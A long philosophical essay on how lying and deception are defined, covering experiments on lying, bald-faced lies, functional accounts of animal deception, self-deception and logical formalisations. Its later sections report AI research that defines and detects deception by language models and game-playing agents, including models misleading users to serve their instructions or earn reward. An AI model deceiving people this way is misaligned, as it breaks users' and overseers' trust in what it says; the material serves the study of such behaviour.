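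Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), ran three experiments on whether people count a true statement as a lie when the speaker believes it is false. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house but tells them she is at the grocery store, which is where she actually is. The first experiment, with 170 participants, used yes-or-no questions and asked some people whether Jacob lied and others whether he told the truth. Of those who read this version, 78% judged that he lied or did not tell the truth, compared with 8% of those who read a version in which he honestly passed on his mistaken belief.

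Turri and Turri suspected that this result, which seems to favour Augustine, arose because participants were adopting Jacob's point of view or expressing disapproval of him. In the second experiment, 167 new participants chose among four descriptions of what he had done. When his dishonest statement was true, 88% chose the description that he tried to tell a lie but failed to tell one, and only 2 of 41 said that he succeeded. In the third experiment, 80 people chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied". When Jacob's dishonest statement was false, 90% said that he actually lied; when it was true, only 10% did. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

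These answers may be misleading. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016) thought participants had taken the last question to ask whether the statement was false. They therefore added to both answer options that what Jacob said had turned out to be true, and Viebahn reports that a clear majority then chose "actually did lie". Szutta (2024), in *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?*, describes a further check by Wiegmann's team, in which a man makes a promise and fails to keep it. Offered a similar choice, most participants said he had only tried to make a promise, though he plainly had made one. People who choose "tried but failed" may therefore mean that the plan failed, as Jacob's did. These results greatly weaken the evidence for a falsity condition, but people who answer "yes, he lied" may still be partly expressing disapproval.

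This dispute matters little for a learner who already has the concepts of belief, falsity and intention, because adding "and the statement is false" to the definition would be easy. It would, however, change which examples teach the concept, since a learner can recognise an untruthful statement from what the speaker believes but has to check the facts to know whether it is false.

### Lies meant to fool nobody

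Carson's two best-known examples challenge the fourth condition. In one, a student has cheated in an examination, and the dean knows it. The student says he did not cheat because he knows that the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. He doesn't intend the dean to believe him, and may even enjoy the dean's knowing. In the other, a witness to a violent crime gives untruthful evidence because he is afraid of the defendant and doesn't want to be killed. The case against the defendant is overwhelming, and the witness doesn't intend anyone to believe what he says.

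Most philosophers who discuss these cases think that both men are lying. Viebahn gives two reasons to think that such a frightened witness doesn't intend to deceive. The witness speaks to save his life, so any deception would be a side effect. And if he knows that his questioner knows the truth, he can't rationally intend to deceive him, because he considers that impossible. Ward and colleagues' test of intention for artificial agents gives the same result. If the dean's beliefs would stay the same whatever the student said, the student would still deny having cheated, so influencing those beliefs is not his reason for speaking.

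Roy Sorensen calls such statements bald-faced lies. In one of his examples, a caller can hear a piano over the telephone, and the maestro's servant tells her that he is only dusting the keys. In another, a journalist in an Iraqi hospital during the war can see patients in uniform, and a doctor tells him, "I see no uniforms." The cups game gives a similar case if the cups are made of glass. Both players can then see the sticker under the red cup, but the adult must lift whichever cup the child names. The child says "blue" and keeps the sticker. She has not tried to deceive the adult, but it is hard to say whether she has lied or has just made the winning move.

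A speaker can also lie in order to reveal the truth. Krstić's *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive* gives an example in which Tony, a murderer, is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police come to the door and ask about him. Pinocchio wants to give him away but is afraid that Tony will hurt him. The police know that Pinocchio's nose grows as soon as he intends to lie, and Tony doesn't. So Pinocchio says, "Tony definitely isn't in my house", expecting the police to look at his nose and work out where Tony is. Unlike the dean, the police don't already know the truth, and they learn it because Pinocchio lies to them.

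### What could replace the intention

A definition without the fourth condition needs some other way to exclude jokes, irony and acting, all of which can involve untruthful statements. The usual proposal is that a liar must *assert* something rather than just state it. Sorensen says that lying is simply asserting what one does not believe. Such a definition then needs an account of what asserting is.

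In 1977, Chisholm and Feehan defined lying in terms of assertion, though they kept the link with deception. On their view, someone asserts something only if he thinks that the hearer would be justified in taking him to believe it, so lying is a breach of faith. In an example of Kant's, a thief seizes a man by the throat and asks where his money is, and the man says that he has none. Chisholm and Feehan accept the strange consequence that he isn't lying, because he doesn't think that the thief is justified in expecting the truth. Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, thinks that they would have to say the same when a murderer asks where one's friend is, and calls that result highly problematic. Surely one can lie to a murderer, even if lying is perhaps the right thing to do.

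Carson's own definition relies on warranting a statement, which means promising or guaranteeing, explicitly or implicitly, that it is true. A person lies if he doesn't believe his statement and makes it in a setting where doing so warrants it. A comedian on stage isn't lying, because he doesn't warrant what he says. Jennifer Saul's version requires the speaker to *think* that she is in a warranting setting. Saul is unsure whether people in a totalitarian state are lying when they repeat slogans that nobody believes.

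Carson's account may not cover the cases that inspired it. He says that two cynical negotiators, each of whom expects the other to misstate his limits, do not warrant the truth of "That is the highest I can go", and so do not lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the student and the dean seem to be in the same position, because both know that the denial is untruthful. Carson might reply that warranting depends on what a practice holds people to, rather than on what they believe about each other. A disciplinary interview holds a student to his answer even if nobody believes it, whereas haggling does not hold a negotiator to his stated limit. But then whether a statement is a lie depends on the rules of the practice, and an account of lying has to include them.

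Fallis first defined lying as saying something one believes to be false while believing that Grice's conversational norm against doing so is in effect. Mark Antony's speech about Caesar's killers is a counterexample. When he calls Brutus an honourable man, the norm is in effect and he doesn't believe what he says, but he is openly violating the norm to convey the opposite. Fallis therefore revised the definition in 2012, so that a liar must intend to violate a norm against *communicating* something false or, more simply, intend to communicate something false. Critics reply that bald-faced liars may not be trying to communicate anything false, just as a servant who says that Madam is not at home is not. Fallis thinks that a guilty man who says "I did not do it" wants his words accepted for the purposes of the conversation, even if he also wants to convey that the police will never convict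 him.

Andreas Stokke bases his definition of lying on this kind of acceptance. Something is common ground in a conversation if everyone accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, believes that everyone else accepts it, and so on. A liar says something that he believes to be false and proposes to make it common ground. Antony makes no such proposal when he speaks about Brutus, but the student does, because he wants himself and the dean to proceed as though he had not cheated.

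But people can accept falsehoods for convenience. Two guests at a party may keep calling someone "the man drinking a martini" when they both know that his glass contains something else. If such acceptance is enough for common ground, proposing to add to it seems too weak to be asserting. If common ground requires more, it is doubtful that the student is asking for it. Marsili instead favours commitment, which means taking responsibility for the truth of what one says. One advantage of this view is that it can cover lies told by promising or solemnly swearing, since both acts commit the speaker to something.

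### Attempts to save the traditional definition

Defenders of the fourth condition can argue that bald-faced liars do intend to deceive, or that they aren't really lying. Jennifer Lackey accepts that a liar need not want to give anyone a false belief, but holds that he must intend to *be deceptive*, which includes concealing information. On her view, the student conceals something because he withholds the confession that the dean needs to punish him. This keeps a connection between lying and deception, but only by broadening what counts as deception. If keeping someone ignorant is different from deceiving him, it is hard to see how withholding a confession from a dean who already knows that the student cheated could count as deception.

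Jörg Meibauer argues that the student and the witness do intend to deceive, and that bald-faced lies are not genuine assertions. The first claim is plausible for some examples. A gambler whose wife finds his betting tickets may deny that he has been gambling in the hope of making her a little less certain that he has. The claim is less plausible for a student who is happy for the dean to know the truth.

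Krstić (2023), who came up with the Pinocchio case, argues in *Lying* that many other supposed counterexamples fail because the speakers in them often do intend to deceive, in less obvious ways. They may keep a false belief going, take part in a deception with others, deceive someone about their own intentions, or have an *oblique* intention to deceive. In the usual sense, people obliquely intend a result that they foresee but do not aim at. Sneddon (2024), in *Lying and oblique intention*, replies that Krstić is wrong about both the cases and the notion of oblique intention.

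If foreseeing a false belief were enough for an intention to deceive, the child who says "red" only because of her promise to her mother would intend to deceive. A learner could then no longer use her case to tell a double bluff from an honest answer, which would certainly be a problem for an account of deception.

Other defenders deny that bald-faced liars assert anything. Ishani Maitra says the student only acts as if he were making an assertion. Jessica Keiser discusses a scene in *The Godfather Part II* in which a witness suddenly denies under oath that he knows of any crimes by the mob boss Michael Corleone. She thinks the witness is making a move in a "courtroom game", much as the child does with the glass cups. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) likewise treat some bald-faced lies as conventional acts rather than assertions. Viebahn answers that it makes sense to ask the student,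 "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", but it would not if he were only acting.

Pinocchio is harder to explain away, because he isn't in a courtroom or playing by special rules. He can't be trying to deceive Tony about where Tony is hiding, because Tony already knows. To remove any remaining doubt, Krstić changes the story so that Tony has left and can't hear what is said. Artie believes that he blushes when he lies and only then, and that the police know this. He tells them that Tony "definitely did not commit the crime", and hopes to blush.

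Followers of Grice might object that Artie asserts nothing, because he isn't offering the police any reason to believe his words. Krstić answers with the example of an honest government aide who tells her superior something true about the economic effects of refugees, though she knows that nothing she says will affect his opinion. She can't reasonably intend to give him grounds for belief, yet she is clearly asserting something. If so, the objection relies on too strict an account of assertion. One could still say that Artie *indirectly* asserts that Tony is guilty, which he believes. But he avoids taking responsibility for that claim, which is the point of his plan.

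A definition of lying has to cover even contrived cases like Pinocchio, and no one has clearly shown that this one fails. Marsili reports growing agreement that lying does not require an intention to deceive, but some still disagree. *Lying and Deception: A Happy Marriage* argues that abandoning this traditional requirement is a mistake, partly because doing so leaves some moral features of lying unexplained.

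### How ordinary speakers class these cases

Philosophers on both sides appeal to how people use the word "lie". Turri and Turri cite several older studies in which adults treated an intention to deceive as necessary for lying. However, when Arico and Fallis (2013) gave participants six bald-faced lies, almost everyone called them lies. Arico and Fallis did not ask whether the speakers intended to deceive anyone. When Meibauer (2016) did ask, participants again said that the speakers were lying, but also that they intended to deceive.

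Rutschmann and Wiegmann (2017), in *No need for an intention to deceive?*, compared bald-faced lies with what they call indifferent lies, whose speakers don't care whether anyone believes them. In two experiments, each participant read one of five stories and said whether the speaker lied, whether he intended to deceive somebody, and how his behaviour should be judged morally. Participants classed both kinds as lying. They widely attributed an intention to deceive to the bald-faced liars but not to the indifferent ones, and judged the lies wrong whether or not they saw such an intention.

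Participants may have believed that the bald-faced liars still hoped to create some doubt, as the gambler might. The Pinocchio story rules this out, because Pinocchio wants the police to learn the truth. Viebahn reports that when Krstić and Wiegmann tested the story, a clear majority said that Pinocchio was lying, and a clear majority said that he did not intend to deceive the police. This is fairly good evidence that the ordinary concept of lying allows lies without an intention to deceive. It is weaker evidence about Carson's original examples, where the public seems to see an intention to deceive that most philosophers don't.

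### What lying adds to the components

Even the traditional definition of lying requires the concept of making a statement, which the definition of deceiving does not. Chisholm and Feehan analyse making a statement as uttering an expression while intending the hearer to believe that the speaker means it in one of its standard uses. Most of this analysis is an intention about what the hearer believes, but it also requires the idea of a standard use, which is a convention of a language. A child who can talk presumably has some grasp of this idea, even if she could not explain it.

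Some replacements for the fourth condition add more to the definition than others. Stokke's common ground consists of what people accept and what they believe about each other's acceptance. The new concept is acceptance, which means treating something as true for a purpose, and a learner who can play a game of pretence may already have it. Warranting and commitment add more, because they involve a social norm. Someone who warrants a statement becomes answerable for it, so others are entitled to rely on it and to complain if it turns out to be false. It is difficult to see how this norm could be derived from belief, falsity, intention and causing.

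Two versions of the glass-cups case show why. In one, the child says "blue" because the rules let her keep the sticker if the adult lifts the wrong cup. In the other, there is no game. A teacher asks her to say truthfully where the sticker is, and she says "blue" out of defiance. In both versions she believes the sticker is under the red cup, knows that her hearer can see it, and does not intend to deceive. On a warranting account she lies to the teacher but probably does not lie in the game, because she is held to the truth of her answer only when the teacher asks. One could try to analyse this difference in terms of what people expect of one another and when they would blame someone, but blame is not one of the components either.

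A learner who lacked this norm could still acquire the concept of deception, because deceiving does not require warranting anything. But examples labelled "lie" would be an unreliable guide to that concept. They would include the student, who neither deceives anyone nor tries to, and exclude Pavel's double bluff. A learner who relied on them might well conclude that deceiving means saying something one believes to be false, which is one of the rival rules that examples of deception need to rule out.

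## Deception without intention

Some philosophers think that deceivers, like liars, need not intend to deceive, and they begin with examples from biology. A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* can answer the flashes of a male from another genus, *Photinus*, with the flash a *Photinus* female would give. When he flies down to mate, she eats him. If the western hog-nosed snake cannot scare a predator away, it turns on its back and lies still with its tongue hanging out, as though dead. Biologists describe both behaviors as deception, but a firefly surely doesn't intend anyone to believe anything.

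Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma. A definition that requires intention excludes the firefly, but one that doesn't needs some other way to separate deception from error, or it will count every honest mistake, as the dictionary's does. Most writers on human deception keep intention and give up on a common account for people and animals. The functional account replaces intention with function, so behaviour is deceptive when its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to.

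### Signals and benefits

Biologists more often replace the intention with a benefit to the deceiver. In an influential version by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation, and the animals that send it systematically gain while those that receive it lose. Skyrms measures how much information a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* by how far it changes the probability of that state:

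I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q | m) / P(q))

Suppose the flash raises the probability of a waiting *Photinus* female from 20% to 80%. It carries log₂ (0.8 / 0.2), or 2 bits, of information about that state. If a *Photuris* sent the flash, it is misinformation, because it raised the probability of something false.

Requiring that the signaller benefit excludes errors from deception. A low-ranking vervet monkey called Kitui tended to give leopard alarms when a strange male tried to join his group. The other monkeys fled into the trees, and the stranger stayed out. Kitui benefited from these false alarms, which explains why he kept giving them. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard also gives a false alarm, but gains nothing from it.

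Artiga and Paternotte object that deception need not benefit the deceiver. They cite an experiment in which some people told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. They know of no animal that does this, but they imagine a monkey that notices an elusive predator and gives the alarm for a different one. The other monkeys flee in a way suited to the wrong predator, which is still better than staying put, while the caller draws attention to itself.

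They also object that some deceivers send no signal. On a common definition, a signal works because the receiver's response to it has also evolved. Birds have not evolved a response to stick insects, which survive because birds mistake them for twigs and leave them alone. Krstić cites such cases as his reason for preferring the functional account to signalling accounts. Stretching the word "signal" to cover the insect's shape would also make lengthening days a signal, since some plants use them to time their flowering.

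### What a function is

Artiga and Paternotte's own definition has two conditions. Something is deceptive if and only if:

1. it has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping another organism from acquiring some piece of information; and
2. it leads to misinformation.

In this account, a function is an effect that explains why a thing exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A screwdriver gets its function from its designer's intention, and a lie gets its function from the liar's. The firefly's flash gets its function from natural selection, because females that gave it in the past caught more males by misleading them.

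This separates deception from error without mentioning benefits. When a monkey mistakes a bush for a leopard, its alarm call misleads the others, but alarm calls exist because they have often enough warned of real predators. A pebble that happens to look like a coin may also mislead people, but its looks do not explain why it exists.

The stick insect easily passes the test. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) say that its shape and colour have the function of producing in a predator the same state that a real branch would, but with false content. The shape and colour do this by partly copying a branch. The predator need not notice any similarity or have the concept of a branch, so the account requires very little mental ability in the victim.

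Two problems from the debate about the traditional definition also arise here. In the cups game, the child who hides the sticker meets condition 1. Condition 2 may exclude the child, since the adult is ignorant rather than misinformed, but then it also excludes the animals that withhold information, which Artiga and Paternotte wanted to include. The second problem resembles the case of the surgeon who operates on Ben's brain. Some parasites act on the nervous systems of small crustaceans and make them swim at the surface, where predators eat them. Artiga and Paternotte concede that a full theory might have to take account of such cases.

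### People who mislead without knowing it

Krstić applied the functional account to people in the article that contains his reply to Mele, and extends it to self-deception in his book *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025). He distinguishes a behaviour's function, which is the nearest effect for which natural selection or a comparable process recently favoured it, from its result, which is whatever useful thing follows. On this view, the heart's function is only to beat, and blood circulation is the result. When the snake plays dead, the function is to mislead predators, and the result is that they leave.

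A swindler tells you that an uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune, and asks for $10 to cover the fees. The function of his lie is to make you believe in the fortune, and the result he wants is the $10. He has deceived you if you believe him, even if you don't pay, but not if you pay without believing him.

The swindler intends both the function and the result, but Krstić thinks that some people intend only the result. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the belladonna plant to enlarge their pupils, because people found large pupils beautiful. According to later research, pupils widen most when people look at someone they find sexually stimulating. Krstić concludes that the women looked more attractive because they gave a false impression of arousal. Nobody knew at the time that arousal widens the pupils, so the women could not have intended to give that impression. Like the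 firefly, whose flash brings her food, they did not know how they got their result.

This example depends heavily on how one describes the behaviour. If a behaviour's function is its nearest effect, then the function of *enlarging one's pupils* may be to mislead, but the function of *taking belladonna* seems to be to enlarge the pupils, and misleading is one of the results. Krstić uses "function" for both descriptions without saying why the nearer effect doesn't count as the function of taking belladonna.

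Krstić's account is clearer about mistakes and accidents, which he distinguishes using an example from J. L. Austin. Suppose your donkey and mine graze in the same field. I shoot yours by mistake if I think it is mine, and by accident if I aim at mine but it moves and I hit yours. Mele misled his son about the keys by mistake. He said exactly what he meant to say, but he was trying to inform his son, so the function of his remark was not to mislead. In *Romeo and Juliet*, by contrast, Juliet pretends to be dead, and the message explaining her plan never reaches Romeo. She misleads him by accident, but her pretence did what it was supposed to do, so Krstić says that she deceived him.

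The accounts give different verdicts on several of these cases.

| | Intention to deceive | False signal that benefits the sender and harms the receiver | Function of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's lie in the cups game, believed | yes | yes | yes |
| Child's honest mistake | no | no | no |
| Lie that costs the liar and helps the hearer | yes | no | yes |
| Firefly's flash | no | yes | yes |
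| Stick insect's shape | no | no | yes |
| Belladonna | no | yes | yes, according to Krstić |

### The paradoxes of self-deception

Self-deception is a problem for the traditional definition even among people. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, describes a man who boasts that he is great at his job, although a friend has seen him fail at many of his tasks. Suppose he deceives himself in the way that a liar deceives someone else. The *static* paradox is about his beliefs:

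1. As the deceiver, he believes that he is bad at his job.
2. As the victim, he believes that he is good at it.
3. He is both deceiver and victim, so he believes both things at once.

People may be able to hold contradictory beliefs, perhaps by keeping them apart in their minds. Krstić thinks it is much harder to explain how one belief could produce the other. The man would have to make himself believe that he is good at his job *because* he believes that he isn't.

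The *dynamic* paradox is about his plan:

1. As the deceiver, he knows that he is trying to give himself a false belief.
2. As the victim, he must not know this, or the attempt will fail.
3. He is both, so he must know about the plan and not know about it.

Some philosophers answer that one part of the mind deceives another, but then it is doubtful that anyone deceives *himself*. Others say that the deception takes place over time. A man who writes down the wrong time for a boring meeting may later believe what he wrote and miss the meeting. This is possible, but the boaster seems to be deceiving himself as he boasts.

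Mele avoids the paradox by dropping the intention to deceive. In his example, Sid is in love with Roz, who refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Sid decides that she is playing hard to get. Mele draws on a psychological theory that people test ideas in ways that help them avoid the errors that would harm them most. For Sid, the most harmful error would be to conclude wrongly that Roz doesn't love him, so he demands a lot of evidence for that conclusion and very little for the opposite one. Krstić objects that Sid has merely made a mistake, because the function of this way of reasoning is to avoid harmful errors, not to mislead.

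On Krstić's own account, a person deceives himself if a desire, an emotion, an interest or an unconscious strategy leads him to do something whose function in that context is to mislead, and it does mislead him. The boaster feels less anxious when he blames his boss for his failures, and he may notice the relief without noticing that he gets it by misleading himself. So he can deceive himself without believing that he is bad at his job or having a plan he must hide from himself.

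This removes both paradoxes, but only if blaming the boss has that function. Krstić considers it fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations like Sid's are designed to mislead. Yet Mele's theory explains the same reasoning by a process with a different function, and the two accounts agree about everything Sid does. Krstić admits that a function can be hard to identify, and in his book he proposes asking whether the person is "being himself", meaning reasoning as he normally does. If Sid misreads only Roz, his desire is probably affecting his judgment. But Mele also accepts this, and it doesn't show that the function of Sid's reasoning is to mislead.

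The proposal also has odd results. In one example, Hanna usually jumps to conclusions about people, and doing so now would lead her to decide wrongly that her partner is having an affair. Because she badly wants this to be false, she reasons properly this time and correctly concludes that there is no affair. Krstić counts her as self-deceived, on the grounds that she is misled about how she normally reasons and why she is reasoning differently now. It seems more natural to say that her wish made her reason more carefully.

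### Misleading by habit

Krstić also allows for people who mislead automatically, without aiming to mislead or to bring about the result. An adult who says "I'm nearly there" whenever someone rings to ask where he is may say it without thinking. This is weak evidence against the traditional definition, because many habitual actions, such as changing gear, are also intentional.

A better test is a three-year-old who has noticed only that she wins a sticker when she names the empty cup to an adult. She has no view about what the adult will believe, so she does not intend to deceive him. But she keeps naming the empty cup because it wins her the sticker, which it does by misleading him. If learning by reward is enough like natural selection, her habit has the function of misleading, and she deceives him.

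On this account, however, she does not deceive him the first time. Artiga and Paternotte say that if a sudden mutation made some animals misuse a signal, this would at first be a kind of collective error, because the misuse would not yet have spread through its effects. By the same reasoning, the child's first "blue" is a lucky error and a later one is deception, although she thinks and wants much the same thing each time. A defender of the account can accept this, since functions depend on history, but it would be strange to say this about two turns in the same game.

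### Two concepts, or too much deception

An intentionalist, who thinks that human deception requires an intention, can reply that "deceive" means different things when applied to the firefly and to the swindler. Some biologists use "functional deception" for behaviour that has the effects of deception without the thoughts that human deception would require. Krstić himself says that "my memory deceived me" uses "deceive" in a different sense from the one he analyses. The intentionalist can say the same about "the stick insect deceived the bird".

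Artiga and Paternotte give three reasons for wanting a single account of deception with and without intention. First, adaptations seem to have purposes, as intentional behaviour does. Second, biologists already use ideas about human deception to decide which animals deceive. Third, it can be hard to tell whether a monkey intends to deceive. The third reason is the weakest, because doubt about what Kitui intends may only be doubt about which concept applies to him. The first is stronger, but people also speak of altruism in ants, and few would conclude that an ant is altruistic in the way a generous person is.

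The account may also be less unified than it looks. An insect's shape gets its function from selection, whereas a one-off lie gets its function from the liar's intention. David Livingstone Smith, who has a similar theory of self-deception, holds that only things that reproduce earlier items have functions, so on his view a one-off intention cannot supply one. Artiga and Paternotte use a broader notion of function to include such lies. An intentionalist could say that their definition combines two kinds of deception, one based on selection and the other on intention, by using the word "function" for both.

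Another objection is that the functional account counts too much as deception. Krstić counts people who wear subtle make-up to look younger as deceiving, even if most of them do not intend to mislead anyone. He says the same of job candidates who follow the advice not to be themselves, and he calls the heightened fearfulness of human babies, which brings them help, "essentially a deceptive trait". He argues that these cases closely resemble accepted cases in animals, such as colouring that makes horns look bigger. But the resemblance supports his view only if animals deceive in the same sense as people, which intentionalists deny. Intentionalists seem to have the better case about the ordinary word as applied to people, but in biology the functional account is better than any account based on intention and probably better than those based on benefit.

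### Functional definitions in AI research

Researchers who study AI systems have a practical reason to define deception without intention, since nobody has settled whether language models have intentions. Taylor and Bergen (2025) adopt a functional definition for this reason in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* They count a model's output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, and if misleading a trusting recipient would help the model carry out its instructions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) likewise ask, in their survey *AI Deception*, whether a signal induces a false belief that leads the receiver to act to the system's advantage. Both definitions rely on benefit, so they are closer to Skyrms's account than to Artiga and Paternotte's.

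Such definitions must still exclude error, because a model can win approval by chance for facts it has invented. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a falsehood as deception only if the model produces it more often when rewarded for it, repeats it reliably in similar contexts, and benefits from its effect on what people believe and do. An error can meet these conditions. Suppose a model's raters mistakenly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and reward the model for saying so. The model learns to say it reliably, and users who believe it are pleased. Chen and colleagues' formal definition could exclude this case, because it also requires the receiver's belief to conflict with the model's own. But that requirement attributes beliefs to the model, which is almost as controversial as attributing intentions.

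### What a learner would need instead

If the functional account is right, something is deceptive when its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to. Misleading still involves falsity, causing and some notion of belief, though one simple enough to apply to a male firefly. A learner could get the idea of a function from hearts and screwdrivers and first encounter deception in stick insects. They would then not get the concept from theory of mind, and someone who perfectly combined belief, falsity, intention and causing would get a narrower concept that covers only intentional deception.

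Theory of mind would still help the learner apply the concept to people. A one-off lie gets its function from the liar's intention, so an observer has to work out that intention to tell the lie from an honest mistake. The two accounts therefore agree about the truthful answer, the honest mistake, the lie and the double bluff in the cups game. A learner could never tell from correctly labelled examples of those four cases which of the two concepts the labels express. The learner would need a case like the stick insect or the three-year-old with her habit, and to recognise the habit, the learner would have to know how she acquired it.

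## How belief, falsity and intention have to be combined

If human deception does require an intention, a learner that understands belief, falsity, intention and causing might try to recognise deception by checking whether all four are present. This fails even in simple cases. In an example of Cohen's, Paul tries to make Mary like him and happens to give her some false beliefs in the process. All four components are present, but he hasn't deceived her, because he never intended her to have those beliefs. The honest mistake in the cups game also has all four. Whether an act is deceptive depends on what the person intends and how that relates to what that same person believes.

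### The same parts in different arrangements

Logicians have a compact way to write such relations. If r stands for "the sticker is under the red cup", then ¬r, or "not r", means that it is under the blue cup. Bₛ r means that the speaker, here the child, believes r, and Bₕ r means that the hearer, here the adult, believes r. Iₛ means that the speaker intends what follows it. These attitudes can be nested, so Iₛ Bₕ ¬r means that the child intends the adult to believe that the sticker is under the blue cup. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) quotes a definition of lying in almost this form from Chiaki Sakama and colleagues. Someone lies that p if she utters p, believes ¬p, and intends the hearer to believe p.

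Two more acts are useful for comparison. In one, the child keeps a secret by refusing to answer when the adult asks where the sticker is. In the other, she is being ironic. A corner of the sticker is visible to both of them under the red cup, and she says, "Well, it's *obviously* under the blue one."

| | Fact | Her belief | She says | Her intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | ¬r | Bₛ r | r | Iₛ Bₕ r |
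| Lie | r | Bₛ r | ¬r | Iₛ Bₕ ¬r |
| Double bluff | r | Bₛ r | r | Iₛ Bₕ ¬r |
| Keeping a secret | r | Bₛ r | nothing | Iₛ ¬Bₕ r |
| Irony | r | Bₛ r | ¬r | Iₛ Bₕ Bₛ r |

The intentions in the lie and the secret differ only in where the "not" goes. The liar intends the adult to believe that the sticker is *not* under the red cup. The child with the secret intends him *not* to believe that it is, so her intention is met even if he has no idea where it is. Putting the "not" before the intention gives ¬Iₛ Bₕ r, which means only that she doesn't intend to inform him. This is also true of a child who isn't thinking about the sticker.

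The ironic child believes and says the same things as the liar, so distinguishing them takes another layer of belief. A liar normally wants the hearer to think that she means what she says (Iₛ Bₕ Bₛ ¬r), while the ironic child wants him to see that she doesn't (Iₛ Bₕ Bₛ r). This doesn't quite isolate irony, because it also fits Pinocchio, who says that Tony isn't in his house and wants the police to see that he believes otherwise. An ironic speaker seems to differ from Pinocchio in also wanting the hearer to recognise this intention. Pinocchio's plan works whether or not the police realise that he is trying to give Tony away.

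Falsity has to go in the right place too. If p is whatever the speaker wants the hearer to believe, one can write "she intends a false belief" in at least three ways, where ∧ means "and":

- ¬p ∧ Iₛ Bₕ p: she intends him to believe p, and p is false.
- Iₛ (Bₕ p ∧ ¬p): she intends that he believe p and that p be false.
- Bₛ ¬p ∧ Iₛ Bₕ p: she believes that p is false, and intends him to believe it.

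Only the third formula defines the intention to deceive. The first also covers honest mistakes. The second excludes a husband who tells his wife that an ugly dress looks good on her. He intends her to believe it, but he doesn't intend her belief to be false, since he would be delighted if the dress did look good.

A learner therefore needs to put one attitude inside another and keep track of whose attitude each one is. Suppose the child thinks the sticker is under the blue cup, the adult thinks it is under the red one (r), and she tries to change his mind. Somebody believes r, and the child intends the adult to believe ¬r. Both statements are also true of the lie, in which the child herself believes r. Here only the adult believes r, so she is correcting him.

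Trying to fix the checklist by adding more detailed entries, such as "the speaker intends the hearer to believe ¬r", would require too many of them. Each step in such an entry is one of two attitudes, belongs to one of two people, and may or may not be followed by "not", which makes eight possibilities. That gives 8 entries with one attitude, 64 with two and 512 with three, or 584 entries about a single sticker. A learner that can nest attitudes can build any of these when it needs them.

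### Deception in a game of attack and defence

Many researchers who build deceptive programs do without a formula. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception. Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues supplied one in 2023, using structural causal games. These are diagrams of chance events, players' decisions and their payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state the definition as follows. A player S deceives a player T about p if:

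1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes p, and p is false; and
3. S does not believe p.

Under the definition, a player believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false. This is closer to acceptance, as in Stokke's account of lying, than to being convinced of p. S intends an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed, some other policy would suit S just as well. This is the test that separated the double-bluffing child from the child with the promise.

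In their main example, S is strong with a probability of 90% and weak with a probability of 10%. S knows which it is, but T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and nothing otherwise. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits it, which is to defend if it is strong and retreat if it is weak. Suppose that T attacks whenever S retreats, and only then. S can expect these payoffs:

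| S's policy | If strong | If weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| The same honest policy, if T were certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

S does best by always defending. T then can't do better than leaving a defending S alone, because this is right 90% of the time. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

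In a round where S is weak and defends, T doesn't attack. It also wouldn't have attacked if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have if it had observed that S was weak, so it counts as believing that S is strong. This is false, and S doesn't believe it. S also intends T not to attack, because if T were certain not to attack, honesty would earn S 3.0 points on average instead of 2.9. All three conditions hold, so S has deceived T.

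T has a false belief, though, only because the definition counts acting on p as believing p. In the ordinary sense, T believes only that S is *probably* strong, which is reasonable. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so T learns nothing about its strength from seeing it defend. T gave S a 90% chance of being strong beforehand and still does, so on Skyrms's measure the defence carries log₂ (0.9 / 0.9), or 0 bits, of information about S's strength. S has kept T from finding out that it is weak, since a retreat would have revealed this.

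S defends when it is weak and would also defend if it were strong, so its strength makes no difference to what it does. By the behavioural test, S therefore has no belief about whether it is weak, even though it has just observed that it is. The definition still counts S's defending as deception because, like D2, it requires only that the deceiver not believe p. It would not count as deception if the definition required S to believe that p is false, as D1 does.

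A more serious problem is that the first condition concerns T's *decision*. The definition requires S to intend what T does and T to have a false belief, but it doesn't require S to intend or even cause that belief. Suppose the child's brother has already convinced the adult that the sticker is under the blue cup, but the adult is reluctant to lift either cup. The child says, "Go on, have a guess," and he lifts the blue one. She intended him to do that, and he has a false belief that she doesn't share, so the definition counts her as deceiving him. It seems more accurate to say that she took advantage of her brother's lie. Paul also counts as deceiving Mary if he wants her to have dinner with him and she agrees because of a false belief that he never meant to give her.

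The obvious repair is to require that S intentionally cause T's belief, which restores the nested formula Iₛ Bₜ p. This makes the test harder to run, because checking S's intention requires knowing what S would do if T's belief were guaranteed, and checking T's belief requires knowing what T would do if it had observed something else.

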